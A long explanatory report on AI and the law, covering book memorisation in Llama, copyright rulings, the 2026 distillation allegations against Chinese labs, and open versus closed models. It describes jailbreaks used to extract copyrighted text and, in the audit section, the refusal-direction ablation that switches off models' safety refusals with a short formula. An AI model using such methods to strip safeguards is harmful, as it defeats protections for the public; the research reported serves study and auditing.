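Stable Diffusion's size supports Justice Smith's description for most photographs. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, quote a 2022 remark by Emad Mostaque, then Stability AI's chief executive, that the company had compressed 2 billion images, or 100,000 gigabytes, into a file of two to four gigabytes. That leaves an average of one or two bytes for each 50-kilobyte image, which is too little to hold a photograph. But researchers have extracted some training images from Stable Diffusion, so her description is too broad as an account of the technology, although Getty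 had not tried to prove that its own pictures were recoverable.

The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest, because GEMA relied on the model's output and Getty on how Stability AI had made its model. Getty's argument would help authors much more if it succeeded, because it would cover every work that a developer copied for training, while GEMA's covers only works that a model can reproduce.

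Justice Smith let Getty appeal because she found that the appeal had a real prospect of success and raised a point of law on which reasonable lawyers may differ (The National Archives, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*). Tobitt (2025), in Press Gazette, quotes her as saying that it could affect "intangible articles such as software more generally". The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Getty dropped its training claim, so the appeal cannot decide whether developers may train on copyrighted works in the UK without permission.

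### How researchers find a memorised book

Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, and A. Feder Cooper, a computer scientist at Yale, have measured how much of a book a model retains. Lemley also co-wrote the paper that casts doubt on whether developers have copyright in their weights. He has represented Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic in copyright cases, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

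A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software then picks one, either at random in proportion to the probabilities or by a fixed rule that favours the most likely text. Researchers say a model has memorised a passage when it assigns the exact wording a probability far too high to be chance.

To measure this, they give the model 50 tokens from a book and calculate the probability that it will continue with exactly the next 50. That probability is the product of the probabilities of each of the 50 tokens, so its fiftieth root is the average probability per token (the geometric mean).

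| Probability of the exact 50 tokens | Typical probability per token | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.9% | Throughout the first Harry Potter book, in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B |
| 0.1% | 87% | Passages that random sampling produces about once in 1,000 tries |
| 0.00000000000001% | 48% | The highest level for books the model cannot have seen |

The last row comes from a control test on books similar to those in the training data but published too late to be included, such as later volumes in a series. A passage that appears once in 1,000 tries is about ten trillion times likelier than the best result for an unseen book, so luck cannot explain it.

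When the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and always followed the most likely text, it produced nearly the whole 304-page book. The output was a 99.2% match for the original, and most of the differences were in formatting or American spelling. The first sentence of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* was enough to produce hundreds of pages of that novel. Earlier Llama models had memorised much less of both books.

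Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* was also in Llama's training data, but the same method produced only a new story with some of Kadrey's characters. Part of the reason seems to be that passages from famous books occur many times in the training data, and models are more likely to memorise repeated text. Estimates of the share of training data a model memorises range from 0.1% to 10%, depending on the model and the method.

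Closed models have memorised books too. In a January 2026 study that Lemley and Cooper cite, Ahmed and colleagues extracted large amounts of copyrighted text from Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They needed jailbreaks to extract text from GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Failing to extract a book from a model doesn't prove that the model hasn't memorised it, because newer methods keep finding text that older ones missed. Testing also takes a lot of computation. Lemley and Cooper's team used more than a year of graphics processor time to test roughly 0.1% of Books3, a collection of about 200,000 pirated books.

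### When do weights contain a copy?

No US court has decided whether weights can be a copy of a work. The US Copyright Act defines a copy as an object in which a work is "fixed" stably enough for people to perceive or reproduce it. Lemley and Cooper think this wording cannot settle the question, partly because it is contradictory. Under a literal reading, a work is fixed only with its author's permission, so no copy could infringe.

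They use comparisons instead. A compressed photograph is a copy even though the file looks nothing like the picture. Microsoft Word can produce every Harry Potter book but contains none of them, because somebody would have to type them in. Whether a model contains a book depends on how much of the text a user must supply to get the rest out.

By this test, Llama 3.1 70B probably contains a copy of the first Harry Potter book, because a short prompt reliably produces the rest. It probably does not contain a copy of *Sandman Slim*, which nobody has managed to extract.

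It is harder to say whether a model contains a passage that appears only once in hundreds or thousands of tries. Lemley and Cooper tentatively conclude that the model creates such a passage when it produces it. They reason that if the one matching output in 1,000 were already stored in the weights, the other 999 would be too, and a file on one computer would hold more texts than the universe has atoms. They concede that this argument has a weakness, because the matching output might have a probability of 0.1% when each of the others has 0.000001%, which makes it far more likely than any of them. Choosing the most likely text instead of sampling at random can often produce such a passage every time.

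Whether a model contains a copy would then depend on the best extraction method available. A company could publish a model that seems to contain no books, and two years later a researcher with a better method could show that the company had been distributing one all along. Lemley and Cooper call their answer unsatisfying. They would prefer a law that covered only outputs that reach people, not the weights.

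That reform would leave a gap for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The model's publisher does not see what people generate with it, so an author would have to pursue individual users. The harm would usually be small, though, because few people would go to the trouble of extracting a novel they can easily get elsewhere. A company that builds a product on the memorised text could do more harm, but an author could sue that company directly.

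### The extra risk of publishing weights

If Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of a Harry Potter book, everyone who downloads the model makes another copy, including a university that wants to test it for bias. A closed model may have memorised the same book, but its copies stay on the developer's servers. Lemley and Cooper see no good policy reason to treat the two differently, but think a strict application of the law leads to different treatment.

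US law limits the effect somewhat, because courts set statutory damages per work, not per copy, so the publisher of the weights would not owe more statutory damages for each download. But each business that downloads the weights could be liable too. The developer's licence would not protect them, because Meta, for example, cannot give permission on J. K. Rowling's behalf.

Closed developers also have a better defence. US law excuses trivial copying, and Lemley and Cooper suggest that a stored copy might count as trivial if users cannot practically extract it. A company that runs its own model can filter the outputs, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can run them without a filter. A closed developer could comply with a court order to withdraw its model, whereas Meta has already learned that it cannot recall weights once copies have spread.

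Publishing a model's weights also makes infringement easier to prove, because researchers can use them to calculate the exact probability of the model producing a given passage. Researchers studying a closed model have to go through the company's service and its filters. A developer worried about lawsuits therefore has good reason to keep its weights private, which makes it harder for authors to check what the model has memorised.

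Developers can reduce the risk of memorisation by removing repeated passages before training, but nobody has found a way to eliminate it. A US court might excuse the copy stored in the model as fair use.

### What US rulings give authors

US fair use rulings have given authors some money but no rights in the models. In 2025 Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use. The judge in Kadrey's case against Meta reached the same result, but stressed that the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. He had earlier called it "nonsensical" to treat the Llama models as adaptations of the authors' books. Other courts have agreed that a model trained on a work isn't an adaptation of it unless the two are also substantially similar.

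Mills (2026) reports in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* that Anthropic still settled with authors for $1.5 billion, after a judge found that it had stored more than seven million pirated books. The authors' successful claim concerned those pirated copies, not the Claude models, and the settlement gave them no share in the models. Because the case settled, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's fair use ruling.

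The first US appeals court to rule on copying for AI training sided with the copyright owner. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service that summarises the points in court rulings. It sued Ross Intelligence, a startup that had used the summaries to build a rival search tool. Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Third Circuit upheld a trial judge's rejection of Ross's fair use defence. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, the question on appeal was based on the assumption that Ross's tool had produced only non-infringing outputs. So a developer can infringe copyright by making a model even if the finished model contains no copy.

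The ruling's reach is unclear. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the judges took care to say that this was not a generative AI case. The trial judge had also reasoned, much more broadly, that harm to "a potential market for AI training data is enough", as quoted by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). This is nearly circular, because owners lose that market only if developers need their permission.

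The same dispute is central to a case that authors and newspapers have brought against OpenAI, in which the music industry filed a brief in late 2026, according to *Music industry intervenes in Open AI's big legal battle with newspapers* (Cooke, 2026). The New York Times has asked the court to order the destruction of every GPT model that incorporates its work. Such an order would give authors more power over a model than any ruling has so far, but Lemley and Cooper doubt that a court should issue one.

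### Lawsuits as a source of information

In US lawsuits, the parties obtain information from each other before trial in a process called discovery. Most of it stays under confidentiality orders, but some becomes public when lawyers quote it in filings or judges cite it in rulings.

In its formal answer to a suit by record companies, Suno stated that it trained on "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet. A musician can learn more from that statement about whether Suno used her songs than an illustrator can learn about her drawings from the statutory summaries of training data. The ruling in Kadrey's case confirmed that *Sandman Slim* was in Llama's training data. Without it, researchers could not have known whether Llama had failed to memorise the novel or had never been trained on it.

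But lawsuits reveal only what the parties need to prove, and disclosure stops when they settle. Companies' answers can be unreliable, as when Meta identified only nine magazine issues. In the Munich case, OpenAI must give the information to GEMA, not to the public. Even the Third Circuit's opinion was sealed at first, and the judges gave the parties ten days to propose redactions.

### Would licences protect authors or the largest companies?

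Supporters of compulsory payment point to what is already happening in music. US record companies and music publishers told the Third Circuit that AI tracks divert royalties from human musicians. The streaming service Deezer received over 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in November 2025 and nearly 90,000 by July 2026. In *GEMA wins against OpenAI*, the German law firm Härting sees very good arguments that developers who cannot rule out memorisation will need licences from collecting societies. GEMA wants fees for training, for outputs and for what users do with the outputs.

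The main objection is practical. The copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson argues that each book's contribution to a model's value is so small and uncertain that negotiating licences would cost more than it is worth. Lemley and Cooper add that developers cannot pay only for memorised works, because they can't test everything they trained on. Collecting societies partly overcome this problem. GEMA, for example, can license a vast repertoire in one contract, but many illustrators and novelists have no equivalent organisation.

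The other objection is that only rich companies could afford licences. At $100 a book, licensing a collection the size of Books3 would cost $20 million, which OpenAI could easily pay and a university group could not. The group would have to build on somebody else's model or give up. But the absence of licences has not protected small developers either. Ross shut down in 2021, four years before any judge ruled on its fair use defence, and blamed the cost of the litigation.

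How courts or legislatures set the fee would matter as much as whether developers have to pay. If developers paid only for memorised works, Meta would pay Rowling but not Kadrey, although it trained on both authors' works. Paying for every work in the training data would compensate more authors, but developers would have to disclose what they used. A fee based on revenue would cost a university almost nothing if it gave its model away. GEMA's members would then earn almost nothing from that model, unless companies that built paid services on it also had to pay.

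## Distillation: who may train on a model's answers

AI developers have mostly argued that they may train on other people's work without permission. Most of them also forbid customers to use their models' answers to train competing models. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI accused Chinese companies of breaking these bans on a huge scale, and US officials began to describe this as theft. The legal basis for calling it theft is weaker than the officials imply.

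### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In *The Law of Knowledge Distillation*, Lee traces the technique to the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean.

Suppose that a teacher has to continue the sentence "The capital of Australia is". It gives Canberra a probability of 95%, Sydney 4% and Melbourne 1%, while a half-trained student gives them 60%, 30% and 10%. A standard measure of how badly the student matches the teacher is

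L = −(p₁ ln q₁ + p₂ ln q₂ + p₃ ln q₃)

where p stands for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's. Here L is about 0.56. Training changes the student's weights to reduce L, which cannot fall below about 0.22, its value when the two models agree exactly. The student learns more this way than from the bare fact that the answer is Canberra, because the teacher's numbers also show that Sydney is a likelier mistake than Melbourne.

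Companies that sell access to a model usually reveal little beyond the text of its answers. A distiller can still write thousands of prompts about a skill such as debugging code, store the answers and train the student model to make them more probable. The distiller may also have the teacher model grade the student's own attempts, then train the student to produce more answers like those that scored well. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, counts both methods as distillation in the current sense of the term.

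Distillation can be cheap. In 2023 a Stanford team built a model called Alpaca by training a small Meta model on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had generated for less than $500. Developers also routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, which is uncontroversial.

### The allegations of 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had systematically harvested its models' outputs, according to Just Security. That month Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Because this averaged only about 700 exchanges per account, Anthropic looked for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of similar prompts aimed at one skill.

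Most of the prompts involved reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. In some of its prompts, DeepSeek asked for "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these to teach its own models to steer conversations away from forbidden subjects.

Anthropic later reported larger numbers. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reports that Anthropic told US senators in June about nearly 29 million exchanges by Alibaba's AI lab. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, named seven Chinese labs. The figures in the table are minimums.

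| Company | February report | September report | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
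| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure | |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No figure | |

Anthropic also alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and had kept Claude's answers for training. Some of those requests contained live passwords and internal company documents. If this is true, it wronged people who had no part in the rivalry between the labs, and their complaint would be about privacy rather than who owns Claude's answers.

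OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, described an attempt that began in early July to extract "protected reasoning", the working its models do before they answer, which OpenAI withholds from users. Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that the company blamed Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link.

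### What the accused replied

None of the three firms accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Moonshot responded in July to rumours that its new model, Kimi K3, was a copy. 李 (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, quotes Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with corporate customers, crediting a new architecture for the improvement. It also reports that Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive who criticised K3 on other grounds, accepted that distillation could not account for its performance.

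Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reports that Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science and technology office, then accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5. According to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, Moonshot employee Randy Xia pointed out that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would deserve a Guinness record.

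The dates make it very unlikely that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's answers, but a developer can add a stronger model's answers late in training. Anthropic says MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. But there is little public evidence about Fable. Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving a model of that class, and most of the Moonshot requests it describes went to Opus models. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reports that researchers also complained about missing evidence.

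China's commerce ministry called the American accusations groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, said that some US firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures against any sanctions. These points don't answer the charge about fraudulent accounts, because using an openly released Chinese model under its licence is different from opening accounts under false names.

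### Washington's response

In April a White House memorandum warned of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which proposes sanctions. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) adds that a 5 June presidential memorandum required agencies to partner with companies against malicious distillation.

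In September the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. It accuses six firms of distillation, "likely" with the Chinese government's awareness, and describes it as the core of how they develop models. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models it says DeepSeek distilled to train its R1 and V3 models, but R1 came out in January 2025 and GPT-5 that August. GPT-5 could have contributed only to later versions, which the advisory does not distinguish from the earlier ones.

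Congress has mostly produced proposals. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, describes an October bill that would have the federal standards agency, NIST, help companies counter foreign distillation. In November, a report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recommended penalizing "illicit extraction" and found that American firms were helping to supply Chinese developers' training data. In mid-November, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass the April bill.

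The companies have lobbied instead of suing their Chinese rivals. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property compliance told Caixin Global that they did so because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. The companies would have to rely on older legal claims, and Lee thinks the outcome depends on how the distiller got access to the teacher model and what limits applied to that access.

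### Copyright and trade secrets

Copyright gives the labs almost no protection against distillation, because a model's answers usually have no human author. Ross Intelligence also trained a rival product on another company's material and lost its fair use defence, but that case concerned summaries written by Westlaw's human editors. Sokhansanj adds that copyright in outputs would let labs control the later use of text they did not write.

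Trade secret law offers developers more protection, but not for ordinary answers, because information sold to anyone who opens an account is hard to call secret. The law also permits reverse engineering, or studying a lawfully obtained product to learn how it works. A customer who honestly buys a million answers and studies them seems to be doing this, and the number of questions alone does not seem to make it unlawful.

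In *Compulife Software Inc. v. Newman*, the defendant had allegedly scraped a mass of life insurance quotes from a website. Anyone could look up a single quote, but a federal appeals court allowed the trade secret claim to proceed because the defendant had allegedly acquired enough of the owner's database to threaten its business. Sokhansanj doubts that this extends to distillation, because Compulife had a proprietary database behind the quotes and also alleged copying of code. A distiller gets a model that behaves somewhat like the teacher, without obtaining the teacher's weights.

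False accounts can also support a trade secret claim, because the federal statute counts misrepresentation as an improper way to acquire a secret. But the lab must first show that the distiller acquired a trade secret.

Hidden reasoning may meet that test. In July Sokhansanj wrote that the case would be different if distillers could get full, nonpublic chains of reasoning, but saw no evidence that they had. Anthropic and OpenAI have since reported successful extraction of this material. The labs withhold it even from paying customers, which is some evidence of reasonable efforts at secrecy. They can also argue that it is valuable because it helps rivals reproduce a model's abilities. A court would still want proof of who took it. This is now the labs' best trade secret argument, but it would not cover the millions of ordinary answers.

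xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI had the opposite weakness. In September 2025 xAI accused OpenAI of hiring its employees to obtain secrets, including source code, which trade secret law plainly protects. Judge Rita Lin, in the federal court for northern California, dismissed the complaint in February 2026. xAI had described what its former employees did, but not facts showing that OpenAI had induced them to take anything or had used what they took. So a company can lose with a real secret if it cannot connect the secret to the defendant. In a distillation case the lab may be able to trace the queries to a rival, but it then has to explain why the answers were secret.

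### Terms of use

Anyone who accepts a provider's terms and then trains a competing model on its outputs has probably broken those terms, but it is less certain that a court would enforce them. In their article on AI terms of use, Henderson and Lemley doubt that courts would enforce many such terms, and they think bans on building competitors are even weaker than bans on harmful uses. A ban on building competitors gives a company something close to copyright in material that copyright law does not protect, and it also restrains competition.

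Judge Alsup's reasoning against X's scraping ban supports them. Other US courts have been more willing to enforce contracts, and an AI lab would cite *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) first. In that case, a company sold phone listings on CD under a licence that barred commercial use, and a buyer put the listings online. The listings had no copyright, for the reason given in *Feist*, but the appeals court enforced the licence because it bound only the people who accepted it.

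European law may help labs restrict how others use their models' answers. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the CJEU held that the database directive's guarantees for lawful users do not apply to a database that neither copyright nor the database right protects. Its owner can therefore restrict users by contract, subject to national law. By the same logic, a lab with no rights in its model's answers could be freer to restrict their use by contract than a publisher whose database the directive protects.

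Even if the ban is valid, it binds only those who agreed to it. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime trained partly on exchanges with Claude bought from data vendors, and such a buyer may never have accepted Anthropic's terms. Damages would also be hard to recover. A ban on building competitors makes competitive losses foreseeable, which X's terms did not do for lost advertising, but the lab would have to prove how many customers its rival won because of those particular answers. It would also have to collect the money, probably in China.

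### Fraud and unauthorised access

The labs have stronger claims over how distillers gained access to their models. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, makes it unlawful to access a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not violate the Act merely by using information for a forbidden purpose if they were entitled to see it. A customer who opens a genuine account and breaks the rule on competing models is therefore unlikely to have violated the Act.

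Returning under a false identity after a ban may be unlawful. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who entered other people's credentials on a public state website to extract protected records. The same reasoning would fit many of the alleged distillation campaigns, if the lab can prove who ran the accounts. But it would apply regardless of how the answers were used, so it does not make distillation itself unlawful.

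### Who is free-riding on whom?

The labs say distillation lets others benefit from research the labs paid for. A sponsor of the October bill told Johnson that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for US companies and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation. The security agencies add that DeepSeek's publicly quoted training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the true cost of its distilled data. Investors have less reason to fund the next model if a rival can acquire in months what took years to develop.

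The incentive argument has some merit, but labs can also protect themselves by technical means. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports early results from Anthropic showing that new safeguards cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%. Distillers will presumably adapt, but if the safeguards keep working nearly that well, the case for a new legal right over outputs becomes much weaker.

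Some objections to distillation concern safety rather than money. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, and says these safeguards do not carry over to an illicitly distilled copy. It also says its own research found that distillation can help a model acquire dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the harvested exchanges contain little about those subjects. It argues, too, that distillation undermines US limits on exporting advanced chips to China.

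Sokhansanj accepts that these dangers could justify stronger measures, but wants the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to first study how much distillation contributes to them. Sokhansanj's example was DeepSeek, which had made some of China's best models even though Anthropic attributed only 150,000 exchanges to it. Anthropic later counted 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks, which weakens the example but doesn't show how much DeepSeek's models gained. The study would also have to compare distilled models with open-weight models that anyone can already download, because a distilled model adds little danger if a free model offers the same help.

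Critics reply that the labs also learned from other people's work. They trained on books, songs and websites, mostly without the authors' consent, and on open-source software and published research. They also learn from each other. Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". In July the chipmaker Nvidia published a letter urging policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with unauthorised data acquisition, according to Caixin Global. Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed it. The signatories have interests of their own. Nvidia sells chips to many developers, and Meta used distillation to build a model released in August.

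The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but it doesn't excuse fraud. The ruling in Anthropic's dispute with authors offers a reasonable standard for both sides. The judge accepted the company's training on books but not its store of pirated copies. Under the same standard, a developer could train on model answers it had bought honestly but would be liable for getting them by deception.

A ban on all unapproved distillation would also do the most harm to developers who cannot afford to train a model from scratch. Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, calls the accusations a "kick away the ladder" tactic. Tian is not neutral, since SenseTime was among the companies Anthropic accused three months later, but a startup in Ohio would face the same obstacle.

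### Researchers who look like distillers

Bans on training competing models can also affect people who have no product to sell. The Alpaca team restricted its model to academic research, partly because OpenAI's terms forbade using its models' answers to develop competing models. Other scientists could study Alpaca, but companies could not build on it.

Audits can closely resemble distillation. Anthropic lists heavy volume in a few areas and highly repetitive prompts as signs of distillation, and a researcher testing whether a chatbot gives women worse salary advice would send thousands of prompts that differ only in the name. EconoTimes reports Anthropic's estimate that its classifiers could block benign requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases, but these mistakes may affect this kind of research more often than ordinary conversations.

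Anthropic now shows users a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text, which makes transcripts less useful to competitors training their own models and to researchers checking whether the model's stated reasons match how it reached its answer.

The exemptions are narrow. OpenAI's business agreement has allowed customers to train models that only sort or classify data, provided they don't distribute those models. A university could therefore train a hate speech detector on GPT's answers but could not publish it for others to test. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2024) warned that AI companies' terms and account suspensions discourage independent safety research. They found the companies' researcher access programmes an inadequate substitute, partly because these lack independence, and asked developers to promise not to sue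 or suspend people who test their models in good faith.

Public law gives researchers only partial protection. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring computer fraud charges over good-faith security research, but its definition of such research centres on finding security flaws and may not cover tests for bias. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for researchers who bypass the protections on generative AI systems to study bias. It reasoned that the obstacles researchers described came mainly from the platforms' control over access, not from the copyright rule they wanted an exemption from.

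The US agencies' recommendation that AI companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation would make matters worse. If a company mistook an auditor for a distiller, the auditor would unknowingly collect false answers and publish wrong findings about how the model treats the public. Openly blocking the account would also deprive a distiller of data, and an honest researcher would at least know to ask why.

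## Open-weight and fully open models against closed ones

A researcher who tests whether a closed chatbot gives women worse salary advice may look to its provider like someone trying to distill the model. If a developer publishes its model's weights, she can download them and run the test on her own computers. How much she can investigate depends on how much the developer has released.

### Four releases

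OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a closed model. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models under its own licence, which restricts how people may use them. DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything as long as they keep the copyright notice. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, releases its OLMo models with their weights, training code and training data. The table shows what the researcher could check in each case.

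| | GPT-6 Astra | Llama and DeepSeek-R1 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Through OpenAI's service | On her own fixed copy | On her own fixed copy |
| Internal workings | No | Yes | Yes, including versions saved during training |
| Whether a given text was in the training data | Only if the model recites it | Only if the model has memorised it | Yes, by searching the data |
| Causes of a bias | She can only guess | She can look for it inside the model but can't trace it to the data | She can trace it to the data and retrain to confirm |

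OpenAI can change its model, or the filters around it, between one test and the next, so a second researcher may not be able to repeat the first one's result. A downloaded model stays the same, and its probabilities can be measured exactly. Suppose a model recommends asking for $90,000 with a probability of 30% if the applicant's name is Mark and 24% if it is Mary. A researcher with the weights can calculate both numbers directly, but one using a service that returns only text would need about 850 answers for each name to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

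Published weights are an imperfect guide to a company's own product, because the company may add instructions and filters to the product or use different weights in it. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the open model it released in October has additional safety training because open weights carry their own risks. Testing that model therefore does not show exactly how Meta's own chatbot behaves.

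Llama and DeepSeek-R1 share a column because their licences affect what people may do with the models, but not what they can see of them. Neither company has published its training data, so a novelist can only test whether Llama has memorised her book. With OLMo, she can search the training data for a sentence from it. The institute's OLMoTrace tool also finds passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data and shows the documents they come from.

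### An audit that needed weights and one that needed data

In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues investigated how chat models refuse harmful requests. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers. The team ran harmful and harmless instructions through 13 open-weight models, averaged the lists for each group and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, r, that separates the two groups. They then removed that direction from every list x as the model worked:

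x′ = x − (x · r)r

where r has length 1. The models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. When the team added the direction instead, the models refused harmless ones. Years of work on safety training had produced something that a few lines of code could switch off, and nobody could have shown this through a company's chat window.

The other audit concerns C4, a collection of web text that Google assembled to train its T5 language model. Google published the script that produced C4, and in 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues, mostly at the Allen Institute, used it to rebuild the collection. Google had removed every page that contained a word from a list of offensive terms. Dodge's team estimated that this filter removed 42% of documents in African American English, 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, and about 6% of those in white-aligned English.

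Someone testing T5 might have noticed that it handled African American English poorly, but testing could not have revealed the word list. The audit did not measure the filter's effect on T5. To prove that the filter caused a particular bias, somebody would have to train the model with and without it and compare the results.

### What counts as open source AI

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that has maintained the standard definition of open source software since 1998, published an Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. For a system to qualify, its developer must let anyone use, study, modify and share it for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must also publish the weights, the code for training and running the model, and what the definition calls "data information". This must be detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system",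 as quoted in the blog post *OSI AI* (2024).

Data information means an account of where the data came from and how the developer selected and processed it, with a list of any data that others can download or buy, but it does not have to include the data itself. Llama still falls short of the definition, and OODA Loop's *Open source AI must reveal its training data per new OSI definition* gives two reasons, the lack of access to its training data and a limit on commercial use in applications with more than 700 million users. DeepSeek-R1's licence would pass, but its account of the data would not. OLMo meets the definition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none supplied the data recipe the definition asks for.

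The Open Source Initiative defends its treatment of data in *Explaining the concept of Data information*, which cites legal and technical constraints. A hospital may be allowed to train a model on patients' records but not to publish them, and a law that permits text mining may not permit anyone to republish the texts. If the initiative's definition of open source AI required the data itself, no model trained on such material could qualify.

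Critics reply that the freedom to study a model means little without access to its training data. *The Missing Third Leg*, a post on the initiative's forum, treats Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, as the kind of system the definition was meant to certify. It argues that people can use and share Whisper but can hardly study it, or modify it beyond limited adjustments. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software projects, objects that the initiative settled the definition too early, when there were few systems to examine, and so accepted the first companies' habits as legitimate. It adds that the process left out the people whose work is in the training data.

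The C4 audit gives some support to both sides. Dodge's team rebuilt the dataset from a script, so good data information can be enough when the sources are public. But this worked because Common Crawl, the archive behind C4, keeps old copies of web pages. Outsiders could not rebuild a dataset of licensed books or users' conversations, however well the developer described it.

Another forum post, *Proprietary Data Considered Harmful to Open Source AI*, proposes a compromise in which developers must release their datasets but people need not have full rights to reuse the data. It cites Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, whose developers resisted proprietary firmware for about twenty years before voting in 2022 to allow it in the installer. A similar two-tier label could put OLMo in the upper tier and a model trained on patients' records in the lower one, which would be more informative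 than a single label for both.

Cassel (2024) reports in *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* that the definition has at least 20 endorsers, including Mozilla. *OSI AI* separately criticizes the definition for making the Open Source Initiative's own approval part of what "open" means.

The EU's AI Act exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties. *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide by the law firm Cooley, notes that these providers must still respect copyright opt-outs and publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission looks mainly at the licence and the weights when it decides who qualifies, so a developer can receive the exemption without meeting the initiative's standard on data.

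### Can a licence on weights bind anyone?

Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open is stricter than Llama's in some ways. According to *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026), products must display the words "Built with Muse", users must follow an acceptable use policy, and a company that earns more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate agreement with Meta. The terms also cover the model's outputs. Lambert, who has worked on OLMo, calls the licence "unproven in court" and says almost nobody has complied with similar branding rules.

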